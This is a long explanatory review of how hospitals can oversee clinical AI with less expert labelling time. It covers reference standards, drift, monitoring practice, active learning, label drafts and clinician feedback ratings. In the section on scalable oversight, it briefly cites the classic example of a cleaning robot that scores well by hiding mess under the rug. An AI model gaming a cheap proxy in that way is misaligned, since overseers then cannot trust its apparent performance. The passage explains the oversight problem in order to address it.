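# Reducing the Cost of Expert Labels in the Oversight of Clinical AI

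## Overseeing clinical AI and the cost of expert labels

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns patterns from patient data and produces outputs relevant to the care of individual patients. Overseeing it means checking its outputs before anyone acts on them, auditing them afterwards, and correcting or withdrawing the system when it fails. Each of these tasks requires comparing the output with a right answer. In medicine, that answer usually comes from a qualified clinician, whose time is scarce. An *expert label* is such a clinician's judgement of the right answer for one case, or of whether the AI's output for that case is correct.

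Three kinds of clinical AI account for most of the oversight problem. An image detector looks for a finding on a scan, such as a tumour on a mammogram. A risk score uses a patient's record to estimate the probability of a future event, such as sepsis or death. A language model writes or advises, for example by summarising a consultation or answering a doctor's question. Image detectors dominate the regulated market. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (Chow, Lee and Wu, 2025) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared 1,016 AI-enabled devices by December 2024, 777 of them in radiology.

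Suppose a hospital runs a brain-bleed detector on 50,000 head CT scans a year, and 5% of the scans, or 2,500, show a bleed. To check the detector's results, two radiologists reread each scan, taking three minutes each. That takes 50,000 × 2 × 3 = 300,000 minutes, or 5,000 hours. At about 1,700 working hours a year per person, the hospital would need three full-time radiologists just to check the scans.

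### The reference standard and what it costs

The *reference standard* is the answer a hospital scores an AI output against. For the brain-bleed detector, it might be a reading that several specialists agree on. For a risk score, it is what later happened to the patient, and for a language model's summary, it might be the summary a physician would have written.

When a radiologist checks an output before it is used, she supplies the standard herself. The radiologists whom Chow and colleagues interviewed described this arrangement for software that measures the outline of the heart or the alignment of the spine, with a professional reviewing each measurement and adjusting it where necessary. This requires an expert's attention on every case, and the check is only as reliable as that attention. People who work with a usually reliable machine tend to stop looking for evidence that it is wrong.

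The most important number in an audit of a bleed detector is its sensitivity, the share of patients with a bleed whom it correctly identifies. To compute it, the auditor has to know how many bleeds the detector missed, and those are among the tens of thousands of scans that it passed as clear. Reviewing only the alarms shows how many were false, but it can't find the missed bleeds.

Updating the model requires labels to retrain it and labels on fresh cases to test the new version before release. In *Opportunities and obstacles for deep learning in biology and medicine*, Ching, Himmelstein and colleagues (2018) named large training sets and accurate labels as conditions for deep learning, the technique behind most image detectors. They also pointed out that even a "gold standard" method in cancer diagnosis, the study of tissue under a microscope, depends on expert interpretation.

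The audit uses two readers because one reader's mistakes can make the detector look worse than it is. Suppose that a single radiologist finds all 2,500 bleeds but also mistakes 1% of the 47,500 normal scans for bleeds. Her labels contain 2,975 "bleeds", 475 of them false. A perfect detector, which flags exactly the 2,500 real ones, would score a sensitivity of 2,500 / 2,975, or 84%, because the audit would count her 475 false labels as bleeds the detector missed. A second reader exposes many such mistakes by disagreeing with the first, and a third reader then has to settle the disagreements. If the first two differ on 4% of scans, the third has 2,000 scans to look at, which adds another 100 hours.

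Some disagreements between experts cannot be settled. Pneumonia on a chest X-ray, for example, is a loosely defined finding that experts label inconsistently, and averaging their opinions produces a consensus that is not necessarily correct. Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024) therefore suggest in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* that it may sometimes be better to monitor patient outcomes than to score a model against a dubious standard.

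Outcomes arrive late, however, and the model can change them. If a sepsis alarm leads a doctor to give antibiotics and the patient never develops sepsis, the alarm looks false in the record. A useful model can therefore appear to be getting worse when its performance has not changed, as Andersen and colleagues also describe.

### From scalable to unscalable oversight

The worry that supervision might cost too much to supply has a history outside medicine. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) discussed it as "scalable oversight", using the example of a robot that cleans offices. The robot's designers want it to produce a result that the user would be happy with after a few hours of detailed inspection. Nobody can spend those hours after every training run, so training relies on signals that are quick to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot can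 then score well by hiding the mess under the rug.

The proposed remedy was to make better use of a limited oversight budget by evaluating the true objective occasionally and an imperfect proxy often. A system might see its true score on only a small random fraction of its attempts, such as 10%. It might request the score on the attempts from which it would learn most. Or people might write rules that each generate many weak labels. The hospital case is closely analogous, with the careful double reading as the true objective and the wording of a routine radiology report, or a click on an "agree" button, as the proxy.

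"Scalable oversight" has since acquired another meaning. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, use it for supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the relevant skills. The clinical problem mostly fits the older meaning, because a radiologist can tell whether a detector is right but cannot do so 50,000 times. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives both definitions and adds that its authors know of no literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output. That paper is about AI that carries out AI research, but the clinical work on expert labels is arguably a partial answer from a neighbouring field.

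Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, adapted the 2016 list of problems for clinicians and placed "unscalable oversight" among the long-term issues. They used the term for necessary monitoring that becomes too time-consuming to provide. In one of their examples, an autonomous insulin pump cannot adjust the dose until the patient has described everything they have eaten in exhaustive detail. In another, a system that learns to dose heparin, a blood thinner, proposes strategies that need inconveniently frequent and expensive blood tests. The burden in these examples falls on the patient and the laboratory rather than on a specialist. Challen and colleagues called such issues "merely theoretical in medicine" at the time.

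The same article raises a less futuristic problem in its discussion of medium-term issues. Medical knowledge, technology and protocols change, so a hospital must periodically retrain and re-evaluate its systems, which "requires costly updating of gold standard data sets". The oversight problem arose in roughly this way, with ordinary detectors and risk scores that do not learn on the job or act on their own. Oversight became hard to provide because hospitals began using many of these tools. Chow and colleagues cite a 2023 census in which 54% of UK hospital trusts and health boards were using AI tools in radiology.

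Clinical AI devices have also failed in practice. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* finds that, of the devices the FDA cleared up to July 2023, 5.2% had reports of adverse events after reaching the market and 5.8% were recalled. Both rates are lower than for comparable devices without AI. But *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* shows that much of the information in the FDA's database of adverse events is missing, and much of the rest is inaccurate, vague or misleading. A low count could therefore mean that the devices are safe or that few people are looking for problems.

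### Why one validation is not enough

A hospital could in principle pay for expert labels once, before it switches the system on, and then leave it alone. Drift rules this out. Drift is a change after deployment in the patients, the data, or the relation between data and diagnosis. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, distinguish three forms. Write *x* for the input (the scan), *y* for the right answer (bleed or no bleed) and *p* for a probability distribution:

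- *Covariate shift*: *p*(*x*) changes while *p*(*y* | *x*) stays the same. The hospital buys a new scanner and the images look different, but a given image still means what it meant before. Challen and colleagues mention an eye-disease system that worked well on scans from one machine and not on those from another.
- *Label shift*: *p*(*y*) changes while *p*(*x* | *y*) stays the same. The hospital becomes a regional trauma centre and the share of scans with a bleed rises from 5% to 8%, though bleeds look as they always did.
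- *Concept drift*: *p*(*y* | *x*) changes while *p*(*x*) stays the same. The neurosurgeons decide that tiny bleeds, which reports used to leave out, now count. The scans are the same and the right answers are not.

Unlike a new scanner, pure concept drift leaves no trace in the images, so only new labels can reveal it. Dolin and colleagues also distinguish between detecting a change and determining whether it does harm. The test for harm is whether *M*(before) − *M*(after) > τ, where *M* is a measure of performance, such as accuracy, and τ is the largest drop the hospital will tolerate. Estimating *M*(after) requires new labels, which are often late, expensive or unavailable. Average performance can also hold steady while performance collapses in one group of patients.

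Drift can be gradual or sudden. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* separates the two for a risk score in the US Veterans Health Administration. It compares scores from 2016 and 2018 to detect gradual change, and scores from 2019 and 2020 to detect sudden change during the pandemic.

An algorithm at the University of Pennsylvania Health System estimates the chance that a patient with cancer will die within 180 days, and prompts oncologists to talk with high-risk patients about treatment and end-of-life wishes. KFF Health News' *Health care AI, intended to save money* reports that during the pandemic the algorithm became seven percentage points worse at predicting who would die. Ravi Parikh, the oncologist who led the study of the decline, told the reporters that the tool had failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation that a patient needed.

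The study itself, *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), reports a narrower decline. The algorithm's identification of high-risk patients fell substantially and stayed down, but its calibration (the match between predicted and actual death rates) and overall discrimination (how well it ranks patients who die above those who survive) did not markedly decline. The team's preliminary figures, from 237,336 visits, help reconcile the two accounts. The algorithm marked 34.7% of visits as high-risk before the pandemic and 28.2% in the second half of 2020. This 6.5-point drop appears to be the source of the "seven points". The miss rate rose by more. Among visits by patients who died within 180 days, the algorithm failed to mark 41.0% before the pandemic and 57.5% in the later period.

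Missing blood tests probably explain part of it. Patients had fewer tests during the pandemic, and visits without a recent test had an average predicted risk of 1.5%, compared with 14.0% for visits with one. Some of that gap reflects a real difference in risk, because healthier patients have fewer tests, but in 2020 sick patients were skipping tests too.

The reference standard here was death, which takes no specialist time to label, but the labels arrive late. A visit on 1 June 2020 had no final label until late November. An auditor who monitored only overall discrimination would have seen little wrong.

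### How hospitals monitor now

Most monitoring of clinical AI is manual, and some systems are not monitored at all. Chow and colleagues interviewed 16 radiologists, ten in Europe and six in the United States, between April and June 2024. Ten of the 16 were not monitoring their AI, mainly because their projects were still in early validation. The most common method was to compare the AI's results on past cases with the radiology reports. Many had used it only for an initial evaluation. Only one radiologist described using software to extract the diagnosis from reports.

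This approach treats the radiology report as the correct answer, although a report is often one radiologist's reading. Using the report as the label takes less expert time than the 5,000-hour double reading it replaces, but people still struggled to find the time. One radiologist had done the work without pay or recognised hours, and another had received no suggestions on monitoring from the vendor. Some departments had put an agree/disagree button on the screen, but participants complained that colleagues used it inconsistently, if at all.

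The sample of sixteen people was small and not random. The researchers looked for radiologists with experience of or an interest in AI, and the interviewer, who worked for a radiology AI company at the time, already knew nine of them. The interviews therefore probably overstate how much departments monitor their AI, since a department without an enthusiast is unlikely to monitor more. A larger 2022 survey, which Chow and colleagues cite, also found gaps in monitoring, with 58.4% of 185 respondents not comparing the AI's diagnostic accuracy with the radiologist's diagnosis. Radiology societies recommend re-evaluating AI models in clinical use at least once a year.

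Hospitals will find few instructions for monitoring clinical AI. Andersen and colleagues screened more than 13,000 records for monitoring methods and kept 39. A third of these were opinion papers or narrative reviews, and another third were simulations. Nine covered methods that had been tested or implemented in a clinic.

Dolin and colleagues report that only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools have a plan for surveillance after deployment, a statistic that appears often in this literature. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* repeats it and credits them. Dolin and colleagues cite a scoping review by Muralidharan and colleagues (2024), which examined the public summaries of 692 devices and found a prospective study for post-market surveillance in 62 of them (9.0%). The figure therefore describes what manufacturers and the FDA disclose publicly.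 A manufacturer may have a plan that the summary omits, and a hospital may monitor a device whose maker has no plan, so the figure is good evidence of poor disclosure but weaker evidence about practice. The FDA's expectations have also changed since then. *From Bench to Bedside* quotes draft guidance from 2025 under which manufacturers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan".

Carrying out an oversight plan takes staff time. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford's hospital, told KFF Health News that auditing two models there for fairness and reliability took 115 hours of work over eight to ten months. Robert Califf, then the FDA's commissioner, doubted that any US health system could validate an AI algorithm once it was in clinical use. Language models add more work because someone has to read what they write. When a Stanford team compared summaries of patients' histories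 with what a physician would write, even the best result had a 35% error rate. The report dates from January 2025 and newer models may well do better, but a physician would have to read their summaries to find out.

Suppose the hospital with the brain-bleed detector can spare 100 expert hours a year instead of 5,000. Two readers could label 1,000 scans in that time, and if the hospital picked the scans at random, about 50 would show a bleed. Researchers disagree about whether that is the best use of the hours. Some would let an algorithm pick the scans that would most improve the detector. Others would use corrections that radiologists already make in their daily work, or have experts write rules or language-model instructions for labeling thousands of cases at once. The hospital could also monitor the data for drift and call an expert only when an alarm sounds, or keep the random sample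 and use statistics to get more information from it. Hours spent on one approach are not available for the others, so the hospital has to decide how to use them.

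## Choosing the cases that experts label

A hospital that can afford to label only 1,000 of its 50,000 head CT scans could let an algorithm choose which ones. In *active learning*, the algorithm uses what the model has learned so far to choose the cases that experts label next, so that the model improves with fewer labels. The argument for this approach is that labeling most cases improves a model very little. If a detector already gives a normal scan a 1% chance of showing a bleed, a radiologist's confirmation that the scan is normal will barely change the detector, and the hospital has tens of thousands of scans like that. The radiologist's label is much more useful on a scan that the detector scores at 55%.

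Some kinds of imaging are even more repetitive. A radiologist may store 15 to 35 images during a thyroid examination, of which only three to five directly show the finding, according to *Generative Active Learning for Label-Efficient Pan-Organ Ultrasound Diagnosis* (Duan, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Each label can also be expensive. According to *A comprehensive survey on deep active learning in medical image analysis* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2023), a radiologist needs about an hour to outline the brain tumours on one patient's MRI, and the median US radiologist earns $219 an hour. At that rate, outlining the tumours once for each of the 1,251 patients in one public collection would cost about $274,000.

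*Physician-in-the-Loop Active Learning in Radiology Artificial Intelligence Workflows* (Luo, Yousefirizi and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which labelling about 5% to 50% of a dataset gave roughly the same accuracy as labelling all of it.

### The loop

Active learning usually starts from a large pool of unlabelled cases and repeats four steps:

1. **Train.** Experts label a small starting set, usually picked at random, and developers train a first model on it.
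2. **Score.** The model makes a prediction for every case left in the pool, and a formula turns each prediction into a score for how useful the label would be.
3. **Query.** Experts label a batch of the highest-scoring cases.
4. **Retrain.** Developers train the model again on all the labels so far and return to step 2, until the budget runs out or the model is accurate enough.

The hospital's 100 expert hours might be enough to label 100 randomly chosen scans and then nine batches of 100. The loop works in batches because retraining a deep network after every label is impractical and a single label seldom changes the network much.

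A detector in daily use could also select scans for labelling one at a time, as they arrive. Luo and colleagues give the example of a brain-tumour model that requests a label only when it is uncertain whether a tumour is present. This needs less computing power, but it can miss patterns that are visible only across the whole pool.

### Rules for scoring a case

The simplest rules measure how uncertain a prediction is. A common measure is entropy, which for a model choosing among *C* possible diagnoses with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_C is

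H = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

With only two answers, bleed or no bleed, this becomes −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). The result is in bits. It is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when it gives both answers the same probability. Take three scans with predicted bleed probabilities of 0.97, 0.55 and 0.80:

- 0.97: 0.04 + 0.15 = 0.19 bits
- 0.55: 0.47 + 0.52 = 0.99 bits
- 0.80: 0.26 + 0.46 = 0.72 bits

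The radiologist would get the 0.55 scan first and the 0.97 scan last. Another common rule, margin sampling, uses the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely diagnoses. It can rank scans differently from entropy only when there are three or more possible diagnoses.

Entropy is unreliable when the probabilities used to calculate it are wrong, and deep networks are often overconfident. Wang and colleagues note that a network can assign a probability of 0.99 to the wrong answer. One remedy is to train several models and measure how much they disagree. If five models give the same scan probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, an expert's label will show which of them were wrong. Training five networks takes a lot of computation, so many projects use Monte Carlo dropout, which needs less. They run one network several times, switching off a random part of it each time, and compare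 the results.

Entropy also mixes up two sources of uncertainty. A scan might be hard to read because the patient moved, or because it shows an unusual bleed that the model has rarely seen. More labels can teach the model about unusual bleeds, but they can't sharpen a blurred image. A rule called BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement) tries to separate the two by estimating the *mutual information* between the answer and the model's parameters:

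I = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

Suppose every run of the network gives the blurred scan a probability of 0.5. The average prediction and each separate prediction all have an entropy of 1 bit, so I = 1 − 1 = 0. For the unusual bleed, half the runs give 0.95 and half give 0.05. The average is still 0.5, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each separate prediction has an entropy of 0.29 bits, so I = 0.71. Entropy alone would have ranked the two scans equally. Wang and colleagues describe an early test on skin lesions in which BALD consistently beat random selection.

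All of these rules score each case separately, so the top 100 might be near-copies of one another. Once an expert has labelled a few scans with the same metal artefact, the rest add little. Diversity rules deal with this by comparing cases, using the network's internal numerical description of each image. The core-set rule, for example, selects images so that no unlabelled image is very different from its nearest labelled one. Many methods combine uncertainty with diversity.

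### Choosing a case and drafting its label

Active learning reduces the number of labels. Giving experts a machine-made draft to correct, instead of having them label from scratch, is meant to reduce the time each label takes. Projects often use both, but evidence that one method produces a saving doesn't show that the other does.

Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University tried several such ideas while trying to predict when patients in intensive care would deteriorate. They needed experts to label which episodes in the monitor data were real and which were artefacts. *Intelligent Clinical Decision Support* (Pinsky, Dubrawski and Clermont, 2022) reviews the results. A protocol that divided the labelling among several experts in tiers took a quarter of the time that fully manual labelling would have needed. An active learning algorithm then halved the number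 of episodes that experts had to inspect. The group also found that experts gave more reliable answers, with less effort, when some of the questions asked which of two patients looked healthier. The paper summarises the researchers' own earlier studies and doesn't include a comparison between the algorithm and picking episodes at random.

In *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of drafts separately. Their detector looks for diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina, by drawing boxes around three kinds of lesion: microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels), haemorrhages and fatty deposits. Two ophthalmologists at the National Medical Center in Seoul labelled the same 36 images. Each corrected the detector's boxes on half the images and drew boxes from scratch on the other half, with the halves swapped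 between them, so every image had one assisted and one manual reading.

The drafts saved no measurable time (p = 0.52). The 95% confidence interval for the average difference ran from 7.4 seconds faster per image to 14.3 seconds slower. The doctors confirmed significantly more lesions with the drafts (p = 0.0058), and nearly all the extra ones were microaneurysms, which are easy to miss. The study had no independent check on whether those lesions were real, so some may be false suggestions that the doctors accepted.

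Luo and colleagues are more optimistic about drafts. They cite studies in which interactive tools significantly reduced the time radiologists spent outlining organs such as the pancreas and spleen. The results may differ because outlining an organ by hand is slow even when its position is obvious, whereas most of the work in labeling a microaneurysm is probably finding it.

### Updating a detector and finding its failures

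Most research on active learning is about building new models, but the same loop can correct a model already in use. In the workflow Luo and colleagues propose, radiologists accept, reject or edit the model's results as they read each patient's images, concentrating on the most uncertain ones. AI specialists then use the corrections to update the model. When a hospital buys a new scanner and the model's performance drops, this workflow should direct experts to the images the model now handles badly, so they don't have to label a whole new training set.

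The scores can also help an auditor look for failures. Among the scans that the bleed detector passed as clear, those it scored at 0.4 are more likely to contain missed bleeds than those it scored at 0.01, so an auditor with limited time should start with the higher-scoring scans. The missed bleeds she finds can show how the detector fails, but not how often, because she looked where failures were most likely.

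Errors that the detector makes with confidence are harder to find by entropy. A real bleed that it scores at 0.01 has an entropy of 0.08 bits, so it ranks behind thousands of scans that are only slightly ambiguous. Concept drift can produce many such errors. A detector trained before the neurosurgeons began to count tiny bleeds may keep scoring scans that show them as clearly normal, and then selection by entropy will never send those scans to a radiologist. Choosing part of each batch at random would find a few of them.

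Active learning also faces practical obstacles. Under the FDA guidance that Luo and colleagues describe, manufacturers should document changes to a device's algorithm and resubmit the device for review if the changes lead to new uses. A hospital that bought its detector will therefore usually depend on the vendor to update it using the hospital's labels. Luo and colleagues knew of few or no commercial radiology products explicitly intended to use active learning. They also note that current payment systems don't compensate radiologists for time spent labelling.

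### Savings against random sampling

The figure of 5% to 50% compares active learning with labelling everything. A hospital that can't label everything could instead label the same number of cases at random. If a random half of the dataset would have worked almost as well as a chosen half, active learning saved very little. In *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring*, McEwen, Zhang and Stowell (2026) reviewed 164 studies on identifying wildlife from recordings and photographs, where experts are also scarce, and found that the comparison with random selection was often missing.

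Kim and colleagues did include it. They treated the ophthalmologists' time as a fixed budget, which allowed eight rounds of 50 images on top of a starting set of 81. They compared random selection with three other rules. One picked the images with the lowest average confidence, and another used Monte Carlo dropout. The third filled 70% of each batch with low-confidence images and the rest with randomly chosen ones. The table gives the mean average precision of the resulting detectors, averaged over three runs. This score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more lesions with fewer false alarms. A box counted as correct if it overlapped an expert's box by at least half.

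| Images labelled | Random | Low confidence | Hybrid | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 131 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 231 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 331 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| 431 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 481 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Random selection was clearly ahead after the first round. This is the *cold-start problem*, in which a model trained on very few labels predicts so poorly that its uncertainty is a bad guide to which cases to label next. The problem would be acute for the bleed detector, because 100 randomly chosen starting scans would contain only about five bleeds.

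At 431 images, the hybrid rule scored 0.40 and random selection scored 0.36, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.28). Every rule had by then used all but 50 of the 481 available images, so no two training sets could differ by more than 50 images. On these averages, the hybrid rule reached the final score with about 50 (roughly 10%) fewer labels. A hospital that had to stop at 231 images would have done at least as well by choosing at random. Kim and colleagues write that their pipeline "substantially reduces the labeling cost", but neither this comparison nor the timing experiment supports that claim.

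Advocates of active learning have a good solution to the cold-start problem. They begin with random cases and switch to an uncertainty rule later. Kim and colleagues recommend this, and their hospital's system works roughly this way. Starting from a network already trained on a large collection of other images also helps. McEwen and colleagues cite work in which such pretrained models needed up to five times fewer labels than models without pretraining. A hospital that is updating a working detector already has a trained model, so the problem should be milder there, unless the data have changed so much that the model's predictions are no longer informative.

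The gains can also differ between common and rare conditions. Duan and colleagues tested several selection rules on carotid ultrasound images, 18% of which were abnormal. With a tenth of the pool labelled, the model trained on the highest-entropy images had the second-highest accuracy of any method but identified only 17.7% of the abnormal cases, compared with 19.2% for random selection. The researchers' own method, EvoDiff, identified 41.5% but produced more false alarms. In a bleed detector, where 95% of scans are normal, a selection rule could look efficient on overall accuracy without improving the detection of bleeds.

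### Committing to a rule before its saving is known

No selection rule is best for every dataset, and a hospital can't run nine of them to the end to find out which needs the fewest labels. *How Many Labels Are Enough?* (Machnio, Nielsen and Mehdipour Ghazi, 2026) proposes a forecasting method called ALDA (Active Learning Deployment Advisor). The hospital runs a short pilot, and ALDA fits a curve to each rule's early results to predict how many labels that rule will need to reach a target accuracy.

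The curve is

A = A_max [1 − (1 − δ)^((B/b + α)^β)]

where A is accuracy, B the number of labels so far and b the number in each batch. A_max is the ceiling that accuracy approaches, δ measures the gain from each batch, α allows for the starting set, and β controls how quickly the returns diminish. With α = 0 and β = 1, the formula just means that every batch closes a fraction δ of the remaining gap to the ceiling. If the ceiling is 94%, δ is 0.1 and each batch has 20 cases, the model needs 460 labels to reach 85%, 600 to reach 90% and 880 to reach 93%.

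ALDA rules out any method whose predicted ceiling is below the target. It then finds the lowest predicted cost among the remaining methods and shortlists every method within 5% of it. From this shortlist, it recommends the method whose cost would change least if the target moved five percentage points either way. This last step is sensible because a regulator or clinical team may revise the target and, as the example shows, labels become very expensive near the ceiling.

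Machnio and colleagues tested nine rules, including random selection, on four public image collections. The collections already had labels, and the program revealed them for the images each rule selected, so no expert labelled anything during the tests. The table gives ALDA's forecasts from a pilot covering 30% of the full labelling run. The last two columns are derived from the paper's figures. BADGE and UHerding both combine uncertainty with diversity.

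| Images and target accuracy | Recommended rule | Random selection | Most expensive usable rule | Saving against random | Labels in the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetal ultrasound, 85% | Margin, 435 | 684 | 2,418 | 36% | 2,139 |
| Brain tumour MRI, 95% | BADGE, 895 | 1,800 | 3,099 | 50% | 1,500 |
| Skin lesions, 70% | UHerding, 1,715 | 4,151 | 4,886 | 59% | 1,486 |
| Breast ultrasound, 75% | Entropy, 209 | 265 | 316 | 21% | 187 |

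The paper's headline saving of "up to 82%" compares the best rule with the worst on the fetal images (435 labels against 2,418). Compared with random selection, the savings range from 21% to 59%. That is still a lot of expert time, and it is better evidence for active learning than the retinopathy study provides. However, a different rule worked best on each of the four collections, and at least one rule on each needed more labels than random selection. A hospital that adopts a rule because it worked elsewhere could spend more than if it had chosen cases at random.

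ALDA is meant to prevent that, but in these tests the pilot was too large for the method to save many labels. On the fetal and brain images, the pilot used more labels than the recommended rule needed in total, and on the other two collections it used nearly nine-tenths as many. A shorter pilot would use fewer labels, but ALDA's recommendations for the brain and breast images did not settle until the pilot reached 25% to 30%. The method could be worthwhile in a project that needs many times more labels than the pilot to reach its target, but none of the four tests needed that many.

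Machnio and colleagues add that a pilot needs only one set of labelled cases. Each rule can rank the same cases, so testing nine rules needs no more labels than testing one. In the reported experiments, though, each rule appears to have chosen its cases from the whole pool, and a rule that does well at choosing from a small shared pilot may not do well on the pool.

The forecasts were sometimes far off. For the skin images, the curve for random selection predicted a ceiling of 100%, but the model reached only 75% after training on the whole collection. The curve for another rule predicted a ceiling of 54.7%, but the actual result was 68.7%. ALDA correctly rejected that rule, which never reached the 70% target, but a hospital should treat ALDA's label counts as rough estimates.

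### Counting expert time instead of labels

Even a reliable label count can mislead, because expert time is limited and some labels take longer than others. Selection rules based on uncertainty select ambiguous cases, which experts may also find ambiguous. McEwen and colleagues make this point about wildlife recordings, where a clear call takes seconds to confirm and an unclear one may need extensive analysis. Tests that reveal existing labels, as Machnio and colleagues' did, don't account for this difference in time.

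Experts also disagree more on difficult cases. Kim and colleagues observe that expert graders tend to disagree on the images a model is uncertain about. If the hospital's two readers differ on 20% of 1,000 chosen scans instead of 4%, the third reader needs ten hours, a tenth of the hospital's budget, instead of two.

Duan and colleagues tried to bring time into the comparison with a measure they call Human Annotation Effort. It multiplies the number of labels that a method needs by the minutes an expert takes to produce one correct label:

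effort = N × (T / C)

Here N is the number of labels needed to reach a given accuracy, T is the length of a timed session and C is the number of images the expert labels correctly in that session. A radiologist who labels 45 images correctly in 30 minutes spends 0.67 minutes on each correct label. If random selection needs 1,000 labels and active learning needs 400, her effort falls from 667 minutes to 267.

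Counting only correct labels is an improvement because experts make mistakes. In the timing study, the three senior radiologists averaged about 70% accuracy and the three junior radiologists about 67%. Both groups were below 40% on ovarian images, so each correct label for those images took more than two and a half readings on average.

EvoDiff, the method under test, uses an image generator to create synthetic ultrasound images, steered towards ones that are hard for a classifier to label. It then finds the real unlabelled images that most resemble them and sends those to the experts. Nobody labels the synthetic images or trains the diagnostic model on them. One round of selection took 6.8 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 19 seconds for entropy-based selection, but it used no radiologist time. EvoDiff had a higher AUC (a measure of how well a model ranks abnormal cases above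 normal ones) than random selection in all 24 combinations of dataset and label budget, and the difference was statistically significant in ten of them.

Duan and colleagues estimate that EvoDiff reduces experts' work by 24% to 84% compared with random selection. However, they assumed that each label takes the same number of minutes under both methods, so the time cancels out of the percentage. In the example above, the saving is 60% whether the radiologist takes 40 seconds or ten minutes per label. The estimate therefore measures only the reduction in labels and can't show whether the chosen images took longer to read. The researchers acknowledge the assumption and defend it on the grounds that every image in their tasks received a single diagnosis, with no drawing or measuring.

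Longer labeling times matter less when a method saves more labels. A method that needs 24% fewer labels saves no time if its chosen cases take 1.32 times as long to label as random ones (1 / 0.76). At 84% fewer labels, the chosen cases would have to take more than six times as long to cancel the saving. The larger savings would therefore probably still appear in a proper timing study, but the smaller ones might not.

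A selection rule could also account for how long each case takes to label. Suppose the scan with a bleed probability of 0.55 takes six minutes and the one at 0.80 takes three. Labeling the first yields 0.99 / 6 = 0.17 bits per minute and labeling the second yields 0.72 / 3 = 0.24, so the radiologist should label the 0.80 scan first. This rule requires a way to predict how long a case will take before anyone has read it.

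Testing a model also requires expert labels. McEwen and colleagues divide an expert budget B into B_train, for training labels, and B_val, for test labels. Cases chosen because they are hard distort estimates of a model's accuracy on ordinary patients, so the two sets of labels are not interchangeable without a statistical correction. Most of the studies they reviewed counted only the training labels. If the hospital divided its 100 hours equally, it would have 500 chosen scans to retrain the detector and 500 random scans to test the new version. About 25 of the random scans would show a bleed.

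## Using clinicians' corrections, ratings and behaviour

Active learning still requires experts to stop their ordinary work and label cases. But the hospital's radiologists already read all 50,000 head CT scans as part of patients' care, and whenever the bleed detector raises an alarm, one of them decides whether it is correct. Recording those decisions would take very little time. Suppose the detector catches 90% of the 2,500 bleeds and raises a false alarm on 4% of the 47,500 normal scans. It would then produce 2,250 true alarms and 1,900 false ones. If recording each decision takes one three-second click, all 4,150 would take about three and a half hours a year. Two radiologists rereading the same scans for an audit would need 415 hours.

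Clinicians who have met the patient also know things that an outside reviewer doesn't, and they can report a problem on the day it appears. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot of an AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the note. At the University of California, Davis, 31 physicians rated 356 drafts from their own clinics. Filling in the rating form took a median of 38 seconds. The physicians found omissions in 18% of the drafts and invented statements in 11.5%, and 5.3% contained an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected.

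Here, *observer feedback* means evidence about an AI's correctness from people who use or watch it, though the term has no fixed definition. They may give this feedback deliberately, as a correction or a rating, or produce it incidentally through their work, as when a doctor overrides an alarm.

Even a small amount of feedback from clinicians can help developers find faults. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) analyses 107 comments on an AI agent in a health-record system. The most common complaint was that the agent failed to turn a plan into structured actions in the patient's chart. The developers worked on the main faults, and error reports fell from 78.6% of the feedback in September to 30.0% in December. Because this is a share of the comments received, it would also fall if frustrated users stopped complaining.

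### Ratings and accept buttons

The simplest form of feedback is a click on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down icon beside an answer. The software logs the click along with the question, the answer and the user's role. An auditor can then count a thumbs-up as "correct" and a thumbs-down as "wrong".

Most users click neither rating button. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) studied a language model that answers questions inside the health records of an academic medical centre. *ClinQueryAgent* (2026) describes a similar tool for questions about groups of patients. In the randomised trial *Clinical Trial Notifications Triggered by Artificial Intelligence–Detected Cancer Progression*, physicians received an email when an AI detected that a patient's cancer was getting worse. The email included a survey asking whether the patient was likely to change treatment soon.

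| System | Feedback requested | Responses | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-record assistant (Unell and colleagues) | Thumbs up or down | 1,196 of 74,729 interactions | 1.6% |
| AI scribe (Taylor and colleagues) | Short survey on errors | 356 of 7,545 notes | 4.7% |
| Cancer notifications (*Clinical Trial Notifications*) | Agree or disagree | 254 of 2,136 emails | 11.9% |
| Population-health agent (*ClinQueryAgent*) | "Was this useful?" | 47 of 354 requests | 13.3% |

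The scribe's rate looks worse than it was because the organisers asked each physician to rate only 20 notes. They received 57% of the 620 ratings they requested, after repeated reminders.

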